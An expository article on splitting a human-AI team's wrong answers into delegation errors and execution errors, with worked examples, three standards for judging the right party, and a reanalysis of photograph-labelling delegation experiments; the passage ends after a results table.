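# Delegation errors and execution errors in human-AI teams

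## Two ways a human-AI team gets an item wrong

A human-AI team is a person and an AI system that share a set of tasks, such as labelling photographs, checking factual claims or reading medical scans. In the simplest version, each task goes to either the person or the AI, and whichever receives it supplies the team's answer. Researchers study such teams because people and AI systems often fail on different tasks, so a good split could in principle do better than either working alone.

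A human-AI team can get a task wrong in two ways. In a *delegation error*, the task went to the AI when the person would have got it right, or the other way round. In an *execution error*, neither could do the task, so assigning it differently would not have helped. Someone who sees only the wrong answers, and not which kind of error caused them, may try to improve the AI when the problem is how the team assigns tasks, or change how tasks are assigned when they are too hard for both the person and the AI.

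An *item* is one task with an answer that somebody can check, such as a photograph to label or a question to answer. The person and the AI are the two *parties*. A *delegator* assigns each item in a batch to one party, and the full set of assignments is the *allocation*. The delegator is often the person, but it can also be the AI or a separate program.

Judging that an item went to the wrong party requires a standard for who the right party was. The simplest is the outcome standard, under which the right party is the one whose answer turned out correct. Other standards use each party's odds of success or what the delegator could have known, and they can classify the same wrong answers differently.

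### Delegation and advice

*Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which participants classified 100 photographs, choosing among ten labels for each. One group could also press a button to delegate a photograph to an image-recognition AI. Participants who did so never saw the AI's answer, but it counted as their own and earned them five cents if it was right. The experiment also tested the reverse, with the AI delegating a photograph to a person whenever its own confidence fell below a threshold.

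With advice, the person sees the AI's answer and then decides whether to adopt, change or ignore it. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compares advice with delegation in a negotiation game. Players could use an AI advisor, whose recommendation they could accept or revise before submitting it, or an AI delegate, whose decision they could not veto or change.

Researchers use the word "delegation" in different ways. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) applies it whenever a person lets the AI's output stand instead of acting independently, including when they accept a code suggestion already on the screen. The paper contrasts delegation with consultation, where a person gathers ideas from the AI but keeps the decision. Under the stricter definition, a person delegates only if they make that choice before seeing the AI's answer, so accepting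 the code suggestion counts as taking advice.

Under delegation, the team's answer is always one party's own answer, so if both would be wrong, the team is wrong. Advice lets the two arrive at an answer that neither had. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a radiologist who suspects a malignant cancer while the AI reports no cancer. After comparing their grounds, they might settle on a benign growth, which is correct. An exchange can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. In the paper's made-up batch of 25 items, collaboration gets right three of the five items that neither party could do alone, but gets wrong two that the AI alone would have got right. The split into delegation and execution errors therefore accounts exactly for the team's results under delegation, but advice needs extra entries for right answers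 gained or lost through the exchange itself.

### Why the team's score is not enough

Most human-AI teams are formed in the hope of *complementarity*, where the parties' different strengths let them do better together than either does alone. This is a demanding test, since a team can easily do better than the person alone and still do worse than the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a review of earlier experiments, uses "augmentation" for a team that outperforms the person alone and "synergy" for one that outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone.

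The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers and found that teams beat people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations. The teams did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better, but only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed that comparison. Results varied widely between experiments. Teams with some division of labour did better, though Vaccaro and colleagues treat that finding as exploratory.

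Suppose a company's human-AI team scores 74% where the AI alone scores 75%. The company can't tell from the 74% what it should fix. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, make a similar complaint that research on AI systems that pass some cases to a human expert reports the team's final accuracy, which doesn't show how much passing on those cases contributed to it. Knowing how accurate the human and the AI each are alone is not enough either, as Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. If the two are equally accurate but fail on almost exactly the same items, they can correct few of each other's errors.

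### The four-outcome table

An item-by-item record of whether each party would have got the answer right working alone does settle it. For each item, both parties are right, only the human is right, only the AI is right, or both are wrong. The shares of items with each outcome make up the *four-outcome table*. The human's solo accuracy is the both-right share plus the human-only share, and the AI's is the both-right share plus the AI-only share. The *ceiling* is the sum of all the shares except the both-wrong share. It is the accuracy the team would reach if every item that at least one party gets right went to a party that gets it right.

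A delegator would need hindsight to be sure of reaching the ceiling. For this reason, *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), which compares fine-tuned language models with senior experts on 89 items, labels its version of the ceiling a retrospective upper bound.

For a larger table with real data, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, put 952 questions separately to OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and to lay people. Both were right on 390 questions, only the humans on 85, only the AI on 266 and neither on 211, so the ceiling is 77.8%. The human answers in this table are majority votes, which were right 49.9% of the time, compared with 43.5% for single participants. A team that will send its items to one person should therefore not use a panel's answers in its table.

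Now bring in the delegator. If the team's answer to an item is wrong, then the party that received the item got it wrong. The other party would either have got it right or not. If it would have, the item is a delegation error. If it would not, the item was lost whoever received it. There are no further cases, so:

*team errors = items the chosen party got wrong and the other would have got right + both-wrong items*

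The allocation does not affect the both-wrong term. Under the outcome standard, the rate of execution errors is therefore 100% minus the ceiling, and the rate of delegation errors is the ceiling minus the team's accuracy.

Shi and colleagues write the same relation with the AI's solo accuracy as the starting point. Moving items from the AI to the human gains every human-only item among them and loses every AI-only item:

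*team accuracy = AI accuracy + human-only items sent to the human − AI-only items sent to the human*

A team therefore beats its AI only if the delegator sends the human more human-only items than AI-only ones. The team's highest possible accuracy exceeds the AI's by the human-only share in the table and the human's by the AI-only share, so the team can beat the stronger party by at most the smaller of those two shares. When one party is nearly perfect, the other can add almost nothing, which is why Shi and colleagues picked tasks on which both make mistakes.

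### One hundred items, worked through

In an example batch of 100 items, the human and the AI would both get 55 right, only the human would get another 15 right, only the AI would get another 20 right, and neither would get the remaining 10 right. The human delegates 40 items to the AI and keeps 60.

| Who would get it right | Handed to the AI | Kept by the person | Total | Lost by the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
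| Both | 20 | 35 | 55 | 0 |
| Only the human | 6 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Only the AI | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Neither | 4 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| All items | 40 | 60 | 100 | 26 |

The AI gets 30 of its 40 items right and the person gets 44 of the other 60, so the team scores 74. The person alone would have scored 70 and the AI alone 75. Perfect delegation would have raised the team's score to 90. Of the team's 26 wrong answers, 16 are delegation errors (six items wrongly handed to the AI and ten wrongly kept by the person) and the other ten are execution errors.

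The second formula shows why the team scores one point lower than the AI alone. Of the 60 items the person kept, they got nine right that the AI would have missed and missed ten that the AI would have got right, so the team's score is 75 + 9 − 10 = 74. With perfect allocation, the team would have scored 15 points higher than the AI.

Fügener and colleagues recommend that a delegator do the items they are certain about and hand over the rest, because handing over an item they would get wrong can never lower the score. In this example, a person who could tell exactly which items they would get right would keep 70 and hand over 30. The AI would get 20 of those right, for a total of 90, and the person would not need to know anything about the AI's strengths. But the rule works only as well as the person can judge their own answers. The person in the example handed over 26 items they would have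 got right, and the AI got six of those wrong.

A manager who knew only the three scores (70 for the person, 75 for the AI and 74 for the team) could not tell whether the team's 26 errors were mostly delegation errors or execution errors. In one possible batch, both can do 70 items, only the AI can do another five, and neither can do the other 25. If the person keeps one of the five AI-only items and hands over the other four, the team scores 74. Then 25 of the 26 errors are execution errors, and perfect delegation would gain only one item. In another possible batch, both can do 45 items, only the person can do 25 and only the AI can do 30. There are no both-wrong items, so if the team scores 74, all 26 errors are delegation errors.

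Even with the full table, a manager can easily count some errors twice. The manager might count 16 items that went to the wrong party and 26 on which the chosen party failed, and report 42 errors. But the team gave only 26 wrong answers. The 16 misdirected items are in both counts, because under the outcome standard an item counts as misdirected only if the chosen party failed on it. To count execution errors, the manager has to leave out the 16 failures that the other party would have avoided, which leaves ten.

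Counting all of a party's wrong answers as execution errors is the same mistake. Some are delegation errors, where the party given the item got it wrong but the other party would have got it right. The AI got ten of its 40 items wrong, and the person could have done six of those. The person got 16 of 60 items wrong, and the AI would have got ten of those right.

A questionable assignment also doesn't always lower the team's score. Suppose the AI is generally better at telling dog breeds apart, but the person keeps a photograph of a terrier. This would be a mistake under a rule that assigns items by general ability, but if the photograph is among the 55 items that both parties get right, the team's answer is correct either way. The person could have handed over all 55, or kept them all, and the team would still have scored 74. The allocation also makes no difference on the ten items that both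 get wrong, so it affects the score only through the other 35 items in the batch.

### When some mistakes cost more

So far, every wrong answer has counted as equally bad. Suppose instead that the items are X-rays of machine parts, and that a missed crack is five times as bad as a false alarm. If the six items wrongly handed over are all missed cracks and the other 20 errors are all false alarms, the total loss is 6 × 5 + 20 = 50. Delegation errors account for 40 of that, or 80%, compared with 62% when every error counts the same. The weighting also changes which delegation errors matter most. The person wrongly kept more items than they wrongly handed over, but the items they kept add 10 to the loss and the ones they handed over add 30.

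When answers can be more or less wrong, a single item can have both kinds of loss. Suppose a house is worth $500,000, and the person would estimate $450,000 and the AI $600,000. If the item goes to the AI, the team is off by $100,000. The person would have been off by $50,000, so $50,000 of the team's error is execution loss and the rest is delegation loss. In general, the execution loss on an item is the smaller of the two parties' losses, and the delegation loss is the chosen party's loss minus the execution loss. Hemmer and colleagues use the same item-by-item comparison to calculate how much of the stronger party's loss could be removed by choosing better between the two answers.

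The human and the model may also differ in what they cost to use. Palomba and colleagues give them separate loss functions, which can include a charge such as the price of an expert's time. With such a charge, keeping an item that both would get right adds to the delegation loss. If the charge is a tenth of an error for each item the person works on, the 35 both-right items they kept add 3.5 to that loss and the six both-wrong items they kept add 0.6, although handing any of them over would not have changed the score.

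All of these calculations require both parties' answers on every item, including the answer the team didn't use. To get that answer, some experimenters have the human and the AI each answer the whole batch and simulate the allocation afterwards, as Fügener and colleagues did when the AI was the delegator. Others ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's, as Hemmer and colleagues did.

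## The right party judged by outcome, by odds or by available information

Every count so far has been based on whose answer turned out correct. By this outcome standard, even a sensible assignment can count as an error. Suppose a person has a 60% chance of labelling a photograph correctly, the AI has a 70% chance, and the two results are independent. The delegator knows both figures and gives the photograph to the AI. The AI gets it wrong 30% of the time, and in 60% of those cases the person would have got it right. The expected delegation loss is therefore 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and the remaining 0.12 is execution loss. Yet the delegator chose the party more likely to succeed and should do so again in the same situation.

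Under the *odds standard*, the right party is the one with the higher chance of success on that item. The photograph went to that party, so the delegation loss is zero and the execution loss is the full 0.30. Under the *information standard*, the right party is the one with the higher chance of success given what the delegator could know when assigning the item. This delegator knew both chances, so both standards give the same result. They differ when the delegator can't see what makes an item hard for one party and easy for the other.

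When the right party is judged by odds or by available information, the losses are averages over many tries, and a single wrong answer may count partly as delegation loss and partly as execution loss. Suppose an item goes to the AI, which has a 60% chance of getting it right, when the person has a 90% chance. The expected loss is 0.40. Of this, 0.10 is execution loss, because the team would have expected to lose that much even if the person had done the item. The other 0.30 is delegation loss. If the AI happens to get the item right, the team loses nothing, but over a hundred such assignments it could expect 30 avoidable errors.

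The outcome split also depends on how often the two parties fail together, which can't be determined from their separate chances of being right. *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (Chen, 2026) proves this for *routing*, where a program picks one of several language models to answer each question. The probability that at least one party is right can lie anywhere between the highest single chance and the sum of the chances, capped at 100%. For the photograph, this range is 70% to 100%. The delegation loss by outcome is zero if the person fails whenever the AI does, and 0.30 if they never fail together. The delegation loss by odds is zero in both cases.

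### Dividing the loss into layers

Write pH(x) for the person's chance of getting item x right, pA(x) for the AI's, and z for everything the delegator knows about the item when assigning it. E[…] stands for an average over items, and E[pH|z] is the person's average success rate on all the items that look the same to the delegator. The team's loss, meaning its error rate, then has three parts:

*loss = (1 − E[max(pH, pA)]) + (E[max(pH, pA)] − E[max(E[pH|z], E[pA|z])]) + (E[max(E[pH|z], E[pA|z])] − observed accuracy)*

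The first term is the loss that would remain if every item went to the party more likely to be right. A delegator who must choose before seeing the outcomes can't reduce the loss below this level. Under the odds standard, this term is the execution loss and the remaining loss is delegation loss.

The second term is the loss from incomplete information. It compares a delegator who knows both parties' chances on every item with one who knows only z but makes the best use of it. The third term is the loss from using z badly, for instance because the delegator overrates their own ability. By the information standard, only the third term is delegation loss. The second term is added to the execution loss, because it would have remained even if the delegator had made the best choice given z on every item.

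The outcome standard divides the first term further, into two parts. One part comes from items that both parties would get wrong. The other comes from items on which the party with the better chance fails and the other party happens to succeed. This second part is the luck in the ceiling, the amount by which the ceiling exceeds E[max(pH, pA)], and it counts as delegation loss under the outcome standard.

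All three standards therefore measure how well the best possible delegator would have done, and differ in how much that delegator knows. The delegator knows which answers are correct under the outcome standard, the chances on each item under the odds standard, and z under the information standard. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, prove the matching order for routing. The most a router can gain from a signal, compared with always using the best single model, lies between zero and the gain available with hindsight. It is zero exactly when the signal never gives a reason to prefer a different model.

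### A batch with two kinds of item

Suppose a manager divides photographs between a person and an AI but sees only the file numbers. Half the photographs show household objects from odd angles, which the person labels correctly 90% of the time and the AI 60%. The other half show dog breeds, which the person labels correctly 50% of the time and the AI 80%. The file numbers don't show which kind a photograph is, so the manager assigns them at random. The team labels 75% of the household objects and 65% of the dogs correctly, for an overall accuracy of 70% and a loss of 0.30.

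If every photograph went to the party with the better chance, accuracy would be 85%, the average of 90% and 80%. But all the photographs look alike to the manager, and the person and the AI each succeed on 70% of the whole batch, so the manager cannot use what they know to raise the team's expected score above 70%. If the parties' successes are independent within each kind of photograph, both would fail on 4% of the household objects and 10% of the dogs, or 7% overall.

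| Source of loss | Amount | By outcome | By odds | By information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parties would fail | 0.07 | Execution | Execution | Execution |
| The party with the better chance fails, the other would succeed | 0.08 | Delegation | Execution | Execution |
| The manager can't tell the two kinds apart | 0.15 | Delegation | Delegation | Execution |
| The manager misuses what they know | 0.00 | Delegation | Delegation | Delegation |
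| Total delegation loss | | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

Of the 30 errors in every hundred photographs, most are delegation errors if the right party is judged by outcome, half are if it is judged by odds, and none are if it is judged by available information. The manager is blameless, but someone who could see which photographs show dogs could raise accuracy by 15 percentage points by assigning the photographs better.

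Real delegators often face items they can't tell apart. Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, give the example of a driver who doesn't know about a hidden driveway ahead and must decide whether to let an automated system drive. In their model, the person groups together situations that look the same, compares their own expected performance across the group with the machine's, and makes one choice for the whole group. The third term of the formula is always zero for such a person, but they can still send many items to the less suitable party.

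### Lucky guesses and answers that vary

Suppose 100 photographs are so blurred that both the person and the AI can only guess among ten labels. Each will get about ten right, and on average they will both be right on one. At least one of them will therefore be right on about 19, which puts the ceiling at 19%, although any allocation of these photographs would score 10% on average. By outcome, about nine of the team's 90 errors are delegation errors. By odds, none are, because the person and the AI were equally likely to be right, and no better way of assigning the photographs could prevent those nine errors.

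Luck raises the ceiling further as the number of parties grows. In an example from Chen, each of ten models has a one-in-ten chance of answering a question correctly. If they answer independently, at least one is right 65.1% of the time, but a router that must pick one model can't exceed 10%. Cameron, Hoos and Leyton-Brown had already described the same problem in *Bias in Algorithm Portfolio Performance Evaluation* (2016), for programs that solve logic puzzles by randomized search. They imagine a collection of identical copies of one program. Choosing among the copies gains nothing, yet their best recorded time improves as copies are added.

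Language models raise this problem even when nobody is guessing blindly, because they usually pick their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. An item might fall in the AI-only row of the four-outcome table on one run and in the both-wrong row on the next. Chen measured this effect using 30 recorded answers to each question from each of 11 fairly small models. Luck added 0.4 percentage points to the ceiling on school mathematics, 3.5 on competition mathematics and 5.1 on graduate-level science. On the science test, the whole increase came from 73 of the 198 questions. For most of the others, luck could not raise the ceiling because at least one model was right all 30 times.

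Luck matters less with stronger models, but its effect can still be larger than the quantity a researcher wants to measure. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), Chen put the same 500 competition problems to three newer models, again 30 times each. Luck added at most 0.6 points. But for one pair of models, a ceiling based on a single answer from each ranged from 95.2% to 98.0%, depending on which answers the researcher happened to keep. Choosing the model with the better success rate on each problem would have gained only 0.58 points over always using the stronger model. Chen also found that three tries by one model were about as likely to produce a right answer as one try by each of the three, so a high ceiling can reflect extra tries rather than different strengths.

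Detecting the role of luck requires more than one answer from each party. With a single answer, every observed success rate is either zero or 100%, so the luck share appears to be zero, whatever it really is. Researchers can run a language model repeatedly on the same item to estimate its chance of success. But a person who sees the same photograph 30 times will remember it, so researchers have to estimate a person's chances from similar items or similar people, and the result depends on what they treat as similar.

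If an AI always gives the same answer to the same input, its chance of labelling one exact photograph correctly is either zero or one, even if it got the label right for a bad reason. If the person is equally consistent, the odds standard gives the same split as the outcome standard. The two differ only if "the same item" means a group, such as all photographs of terriers. Anyone using the odds standard therefore has to state how finely they describe an item. This choice matters less under the information standard, because a delegator who can't predict which terriers the AI will recognise can rely only on average accuracy.

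### A delegator who could have looked more closely

The information standard also has a weakness, because a delegator can reduce their delegation loss by knowing less. The manager who saw only file numbers had a delegation loss of zero. Suppose they could have opened a thumbnail of each photograph and identified its kind correctly 80% of the time. Among photographs that looked like household objects, the person would succeed on 82% and the AI on 64%. Among those that looked like dogs, the person would succeed on 58% and the AI on 76%. Assigning each photograph according to its thumbnail would bring the team's accuracy to 79%.

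If z includes what the thumbnails show, the manager who still assigned photographs at random has a delegation loss of 0.09, and the loss from not knowing falls from 0.15 to 0.06. If z includes only the file numbers, the delegation loss is zero again. "Could know" must therefore cover evidence that the delegator had a reasonable chance to gather, allowing for the effort involved. If the effort of opening a thumbnail outweighs 0.09 of an error, the manager was right not to open it.

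*The Routing Plateau* (2026) compares 21 methods for routing questions to models on five benchmarks. Many reach about the same accuracy, far below what choosing the best model for each question in hindsight would achieve. More training data and larger or more thoroughly trained text encoders added only 1.24 points on average across eight routers. All these routers choose a model after reading the question but before any model has tried to answer it. The paper suggests letting them see part of an attempt, which might reveal difficulties that the wording of the question doesn't. Much of the shortfall may be due to missing information if the routers are judged on the question alone, but some of it becomes delegation loss if they are judged on evidence that a short trial could have supplied.

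### Grading the result or the strategy

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes a similar distinction for people who receive AI advice. Under *outcome-graded reliance*, a person relies on the AI appropriately if they accept its advice when it is correct and reject it when it is wrong. Under *strategy-graded reliance*, they should accept it when they can expect the AI to do better than they would. Fok and Weld prefer the second definition, and their main argument concerns two loan applications with identical details. The AI predicts that neither applicant will default, but one of them does. Judged by outcome, the lender should have followed the AI in only one case, although nothing distinguished the two at the time. Fok and Weld also describe an AI that is right 99.999% of the time and a person who is right 60% of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the AI, they have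 made the right decision even when the AI is wrong.

Fok and Weld's third example is less damaging to an account that also reports execution errors. Avery and Blake can both tell perfectly when the AI is right, which is on 10% of items. They follow it on those and do the rest themselves. Avery, who is right 80% of the time alone, scores 82%, and Blake, who is right 50% of the time alone, scores 55%. Fok and Weld object that both get near-perfect ratings when reliance is graded by outcome, despite this gap. But those ratings measure their choices about when to follow the AI, which are equally good. In the split used here, neither makes any delegation errors, and their execution error rates of 18% and 45% account for the difference in accuracy.

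Strategy-graded reliance covers both the odds and the information standards. Which one applies depends on what information the person should base the expectation on, a question Fok and Weld raise themselves. They consider the parties' past records, the details of the case, and the AI's recommendation and explanation. Someone who knows only the past records can do no better than always choosing the stronger party, so the team can't outperform that party. An experienced photographer does better by using the details of the case, for example by overriding the camera's automatic exposure in snow, where it tends to fail.

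Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, add two objections to grading by outcome. First, it treats a near-tie like a large mistake. If a person keeps an item that they have a 60% chance of getting right and the AI has a 70% chance, the chance of success is 10 percentage points lower than if they had delegated it. With chances of 20% and 90%, it is 70 points lower. Grading by outcome counts either choice as one delegation error if the person fails and the AI would have succeeded. Second, the usual measures can contradict each other. In some experiments the team did worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people followed the AI too little. Yet most of the errors came from accepting its wrong advice, which researchers count as following it too much.

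Part of that contradiction comes from a cruder way of scoring than the outcome standard. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments, all of which scored people's reliance by whether the answers proved correct. Ten used what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which says a person relied too much on the AI if they started with a wrong answer, received wrong advice and ended with a wrong answer. Ignoring the AI would not have helped on such a both-wrong item. Another ten experiments used a newer measure that looks only at cases where one party was right and the other wrong. This measure is close to the outcome standard, although luck still affects the result.

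Despite these objections, the outcome standard has a large practical advantage. It requires only an answer key and one answer from each party, so two researchers with the same records will get the same split. It is also the right standard for asking what happened in a particular batch, such as how many of last month's misread scans the other party had read correctly. The odds standard better describes what an ideal delegator could gain in future, but it depends on chances that nobody observes directly. The information standard is the fairest way to judge a delegator, provided that someone else decides what the delegator could have known. It also assumes that the delegator knows how often each party succeeds on items that look a certain way, which a newcomer to the team has had no chance to learn.

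### Estimating the best attainable score

To separate the second and third terms of the formula, a researcher needs E[max(E[pH|z], E[pA|z])], the best score attainable with the delegator's information. One method is to group the items that look the same to the delegator, find which party got more of each group right, and credit the team with that party's score. This works when each group is large but fails when almost every item looks different, as with hotel reviews or X-rays, because each group then contains a single item. The "better" party is then whichever one got that item right, so the estimate rises to the hindsight ceiling.

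The manager's photographs show how large the overstatement can be. Suppose they arrive in folders whose names are unrelated to their contents, so that the best attainable score is still 70%. A researcher picks the better party for each folder and scores the choice on the same photographs. The expected estimate is 93% with one photograph per folder, 88% with two, about 78% with ten and about 73% with a hundred. The estimates are too high because the researcher has partly picked whichever party got lucky in each folder, then counted that luck as skill. If the researcher picks the party using half of each folder and scores it on the other half, the estimate averages 70%.

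Guo and colleagues deal with this by calculating an upper and a lower bound on the best attainable score. For the upper bound, they fit the choices to the observed answers as described, which treats chance successes as if the delegator could have foreseen them. For the lower bound, they sort similar items into a limited number of groups, choose a party for each group and check the result on held-back data. A delegator who saw the items in full could do this sorting too, so the best attainable score must be at least as high as the groups allow. They use the held-back data to choose the number of groups, because too few hide useful differences and too many bring back the overfitting. They also repeat the calculation on random resamples of the observations to see how much the bounds vary.

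Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments, using the upper bound for the main results. The lower bound, used as a check, supported the same conclusions. People in these experiments saw both the item and the AI's advice, so z includes the two parties' answers but not which of them is correct. Guo and colleagues then divided the third term into reliance loss, from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, from following it on the wrong items.

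The size of the overstatement varies. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, ran 21 language models ten times on each question in 16 benchmarks. Picking the model with the best average on each question and reporting that same average inflated accuracy by up to 8.7%. They show that the bias grows with the number of models and usually shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes about four times as many runs. The bias should be smaller for a human-AI team because it has only two parties, but researchers often have only one answer from each, which makes the bias larger.

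The same problem can arise with only one model. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) examines how many times a model should attempt a science problem before taking a majority vote. Choosing the best number for each problem appeared to offer gains of 14 points for one model and 17 for another. Choosing the number using half of the answers and scoring it on the other half lowered these maximum gains by 2.2 and 2.6 points, and a further check suggested they were overstated by four to five points. The likely gains are therefore nearer 10 to 12 points for the first model and 11 to 14 for the second.

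Scoring on held-back data carries the opposite risk, that a poor method of choosing may miss available information. Shihab and colleagues tested eight small models on four benchmarks, where choosing the best model for each question in hindsight would have gained 9.7 to 30.7 points over the best single model. The best router captured only 7.5% to 14.4% of that gain. Each model gave a fixed answer to each question, so luck between runs can't explain the rest. The cause could be missing information or the routers' failure to use what was there, and Shihab and colleagues warn that a router's failure doesn't prove that the question held no useful clues. If a team's accuracy is below both of Guo and colleagues' bounds, the gap to the lower bound is delegation loss by the information standard. The gap between the bounds may be delegation loss, missing information or luck.

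## What the split shows in image classification

In the photograph-labelling experiment described earlier, Fügener and colleagues compared teams in which the person delegated with teams in which the AI did. Both kinds of team labelled the same 100 photographs, so the results show how much the choice of delegator can matter. The photographs showed animals and everyday objects and came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The AI was Inception v3, a 2016 image classifier trained on ImageNet. The people were crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short jobs for pay.

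The detailed figures come from a working paper that the researchers revised in 2021. Fügener and colleagues report the same pattern and explanation in the abstract of the published 2022 article, but without the percentages.

### The first experiment

In August 2018 the researchers randomly divided 449 workers into three groups. One group of 149 labelled every photograph with no AI. Another 154 could delegate any photograph to the AI and were told its overall accuracy. The other 146 also labelled every photograph themselves, but the researchers later used their answers to simulate teams in which the AI delegates to the human, an arrangement they call *inversion*.

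Inception v3 gives each possible label a score between zero and one that estimates the chance the label is correct. In the simulation, the AI kept a photograph if its top score was at least 0.717, the average accuracy of the workers who had no AI, and otherwise handed it to the person. For example, if the AI's best label was "poodle" with a score of 0.55, the photograph went to the person, because a typical person is right about 72% of the time. The simulation paired the AI with each of the 146 workers.

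Each of the ten answer options came with 13 example photographs, so workers didn't need to know the names of dog breeds. Besides the payment for correct answers, workers earned a dollar if they estimated their own score to within five images. The job took about an hour.

Workers alone labelled 71.7% of the photographs correctly, and the AI alone labelled 77.0%. Accuracy was 74.0% when workers delegated and 87.0% when the AI delegated. The small gain from letting workers delegate could be due to chance (p = 0.12), but the 13-point gap between the two kinds of delegation almost certainly isn't (p < 0.001). Only three of the 146 simulated teams did worse than the AI alone. The exact threshold mattered little, since accuracy stayed above 84% for thresholds from 0.65 to 0.81.

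### Splitting the errors

Fügener and colleagues also report a ceiling of 89.9%. They publish neither a four-outcome table nor a split of the errors, but simple arithmetic on their averages gives both:

- *neither right:* 100 − 89.9 = 10.1%
- *only the human right:* 89.9 − 77.0 = 12.9%
- *only the AI right:* 89.9 − 71.7 = 18.2%
- *both right:* 71.7 + 77.0 − 89.9 = 58.8%

Each arrangement's delegation errors are then the ceiling minus its accuracy. Leaving all the work to one party is also an allocation, so it has delegation errors too.

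| Arrangement | Accuracy (%) | Delegation errors (points) | Both-wrong items (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person does everything | 71.7 | 18.2 | 10.1 |
| AI does everything | 77.0 | 12.9 | 10.1 |
| Person delegates | 74.0 | 15.9 | 10.1 |
| AI delegates | 87.0 | 2.9 | 10.1 |

Delegation errors made up about 61% of the team's errors when people delegated and about 22% when the AI did. Perfect delegation would have raised the AI's score by 12.9 points, and the simple threshold rule raised it by 10.0. Workers could have gained 18.2 points over working alone, but gained only 2.3.

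The split for the workers who delegated is less certain than it looks in the table. They never labelled the photographs they handed over, so nobody knows how many of those they would have got right. The 15.9 points come from subtracting their score from a ceiling calculated from other workers' answers. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, but having a button to skip a photograph may change how hard people try.

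It is also unclear which workers the ceiling describes. Fügener and colleagues attribute it to "Treatment 1", apparently the workers with no AI, in the results, but to the workers in the inversion condition in the discussion. If it describes the workers with no AI, the four-outcome table covers a single group, but the 2.9 points compare one group's ceiling with another's score. If it describes the inversion workers, the 2.9 points are exact, but the both-right and AI-only shares combine two groups. The other two shares depend only on the ceiling and the AI's score, so they hold for whichever group the ceiling describes. Some of the human-only share is also due to luck.

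The people and the AI may also have had different tasks. People chose from ten labels, while the AI seems to have chosen from all 1,000 it was trained to recognise. An earlier version of the paper, *Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019), reports that the correct label was among the AI's top five for 94 of the 100 photographs. Limiting the AI to the ten labels people saw might therefore have corrected some of its 23 mistakes, which would have shrunk both the human-only and the both-wrong shares.

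### Which photographs the AI handed over

The 2019 version also reports that the AI was right on 98.6% of the photographs it kept. With only 100 photographs in total, the AI must have kept 69 to 74 and got one wrong. It therefore handed over 22 of the 23 photographs it would have got wrong, along with four to nine it would have got right. To reach the reported 87.0%, people must have correctly labelled 14 to 19 of the 26 to 31 photographs they received.

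By these counts, at most one of the AI's 2.9 points of delegation errors came from the one photograph it kept and got wrong. The rest came from photographs it handed over although it was right and the person was wrong.

Fügener and colleagues use the word *metaknowledge* for a party's ability to tell which items it can and cannot do. Inception v3 could delegate well because its scores were low on nearly all the photographs it got wrong. Its scores also averaged 0.77, almost exactly its true accuracy, but a classifier that gave every photograph a score of 0.77 would have the same average and no way to tell which ones to hand over.

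The threshold could probably have been slightly better. It was set as if people were equally likely to be right on every photograph, but photographs with low AI scores tend to be harder for people too. *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans* (Fügener, Walzner and Gupta, 2025) uses the same task and classifier, with data from August 2019. Its online appendix gives a person's estimated accuracy as 0.44 + 0.31 × the AI's score. The two are equal when the AI's score is about 0.64. If the scores are accurate, the AI should keep photographs that score between 0.64 and 0.717, which the original rule gives to the person.

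### What people did with the button

Fügener and colleagues compared each photograph's difficulty with how often workers delegated it. They measured difficulty by the share of workers without AI who got the photograph right. Among the 59 photographs that at least 70% of those workers got right, people delegated the harder ones more often. The fitted delegation rate falls from about 18% for a photograph that 70% got right to about 5% for one that 95% got right.

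Among the 41 harder photographs, difficulty had no detectable effect on how often workers delegated. They delegated about 17% to 19% of the time, whether 20% or 60% of people get the photograph right. Fügener and colleagues describe this as random delegation.

A flat delegation rate can be correct, however. Someone who could recognise these 41 photographs, and knew only that the AI was right 77% of the time overall, should have delegated all of them, giving a flat rate of 100%. The low rate therefore needs explaining as much as its flatness does.

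Fügener and colleagues considered three explanations. People might not know a good rule for delegating, they might not want to use the AI, or they might be unable to tell which photographs they would get wrong. The researchers tested these explanations in a second experiment with 453 new workers, who all rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. One group could delegate as before. Another was advised to classify a photograph themselves only if their certainty was 4, and to delegate the rest. For the last group, the computer applied this rule automatically.

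The table below gives the results. The errors are split on the assumption that the ceiling from the first experiment still applies, since the photographs were the same.

| Group | Share delegated (%) | Accuracy (%) | Implied delegation errors (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 13.1 | 74.8 | 15.1 |
| Rule explained | 34.2 | 76.7 | 13.2 |
| Rule enforced | 33.5 | 77.5 | 12.4 |

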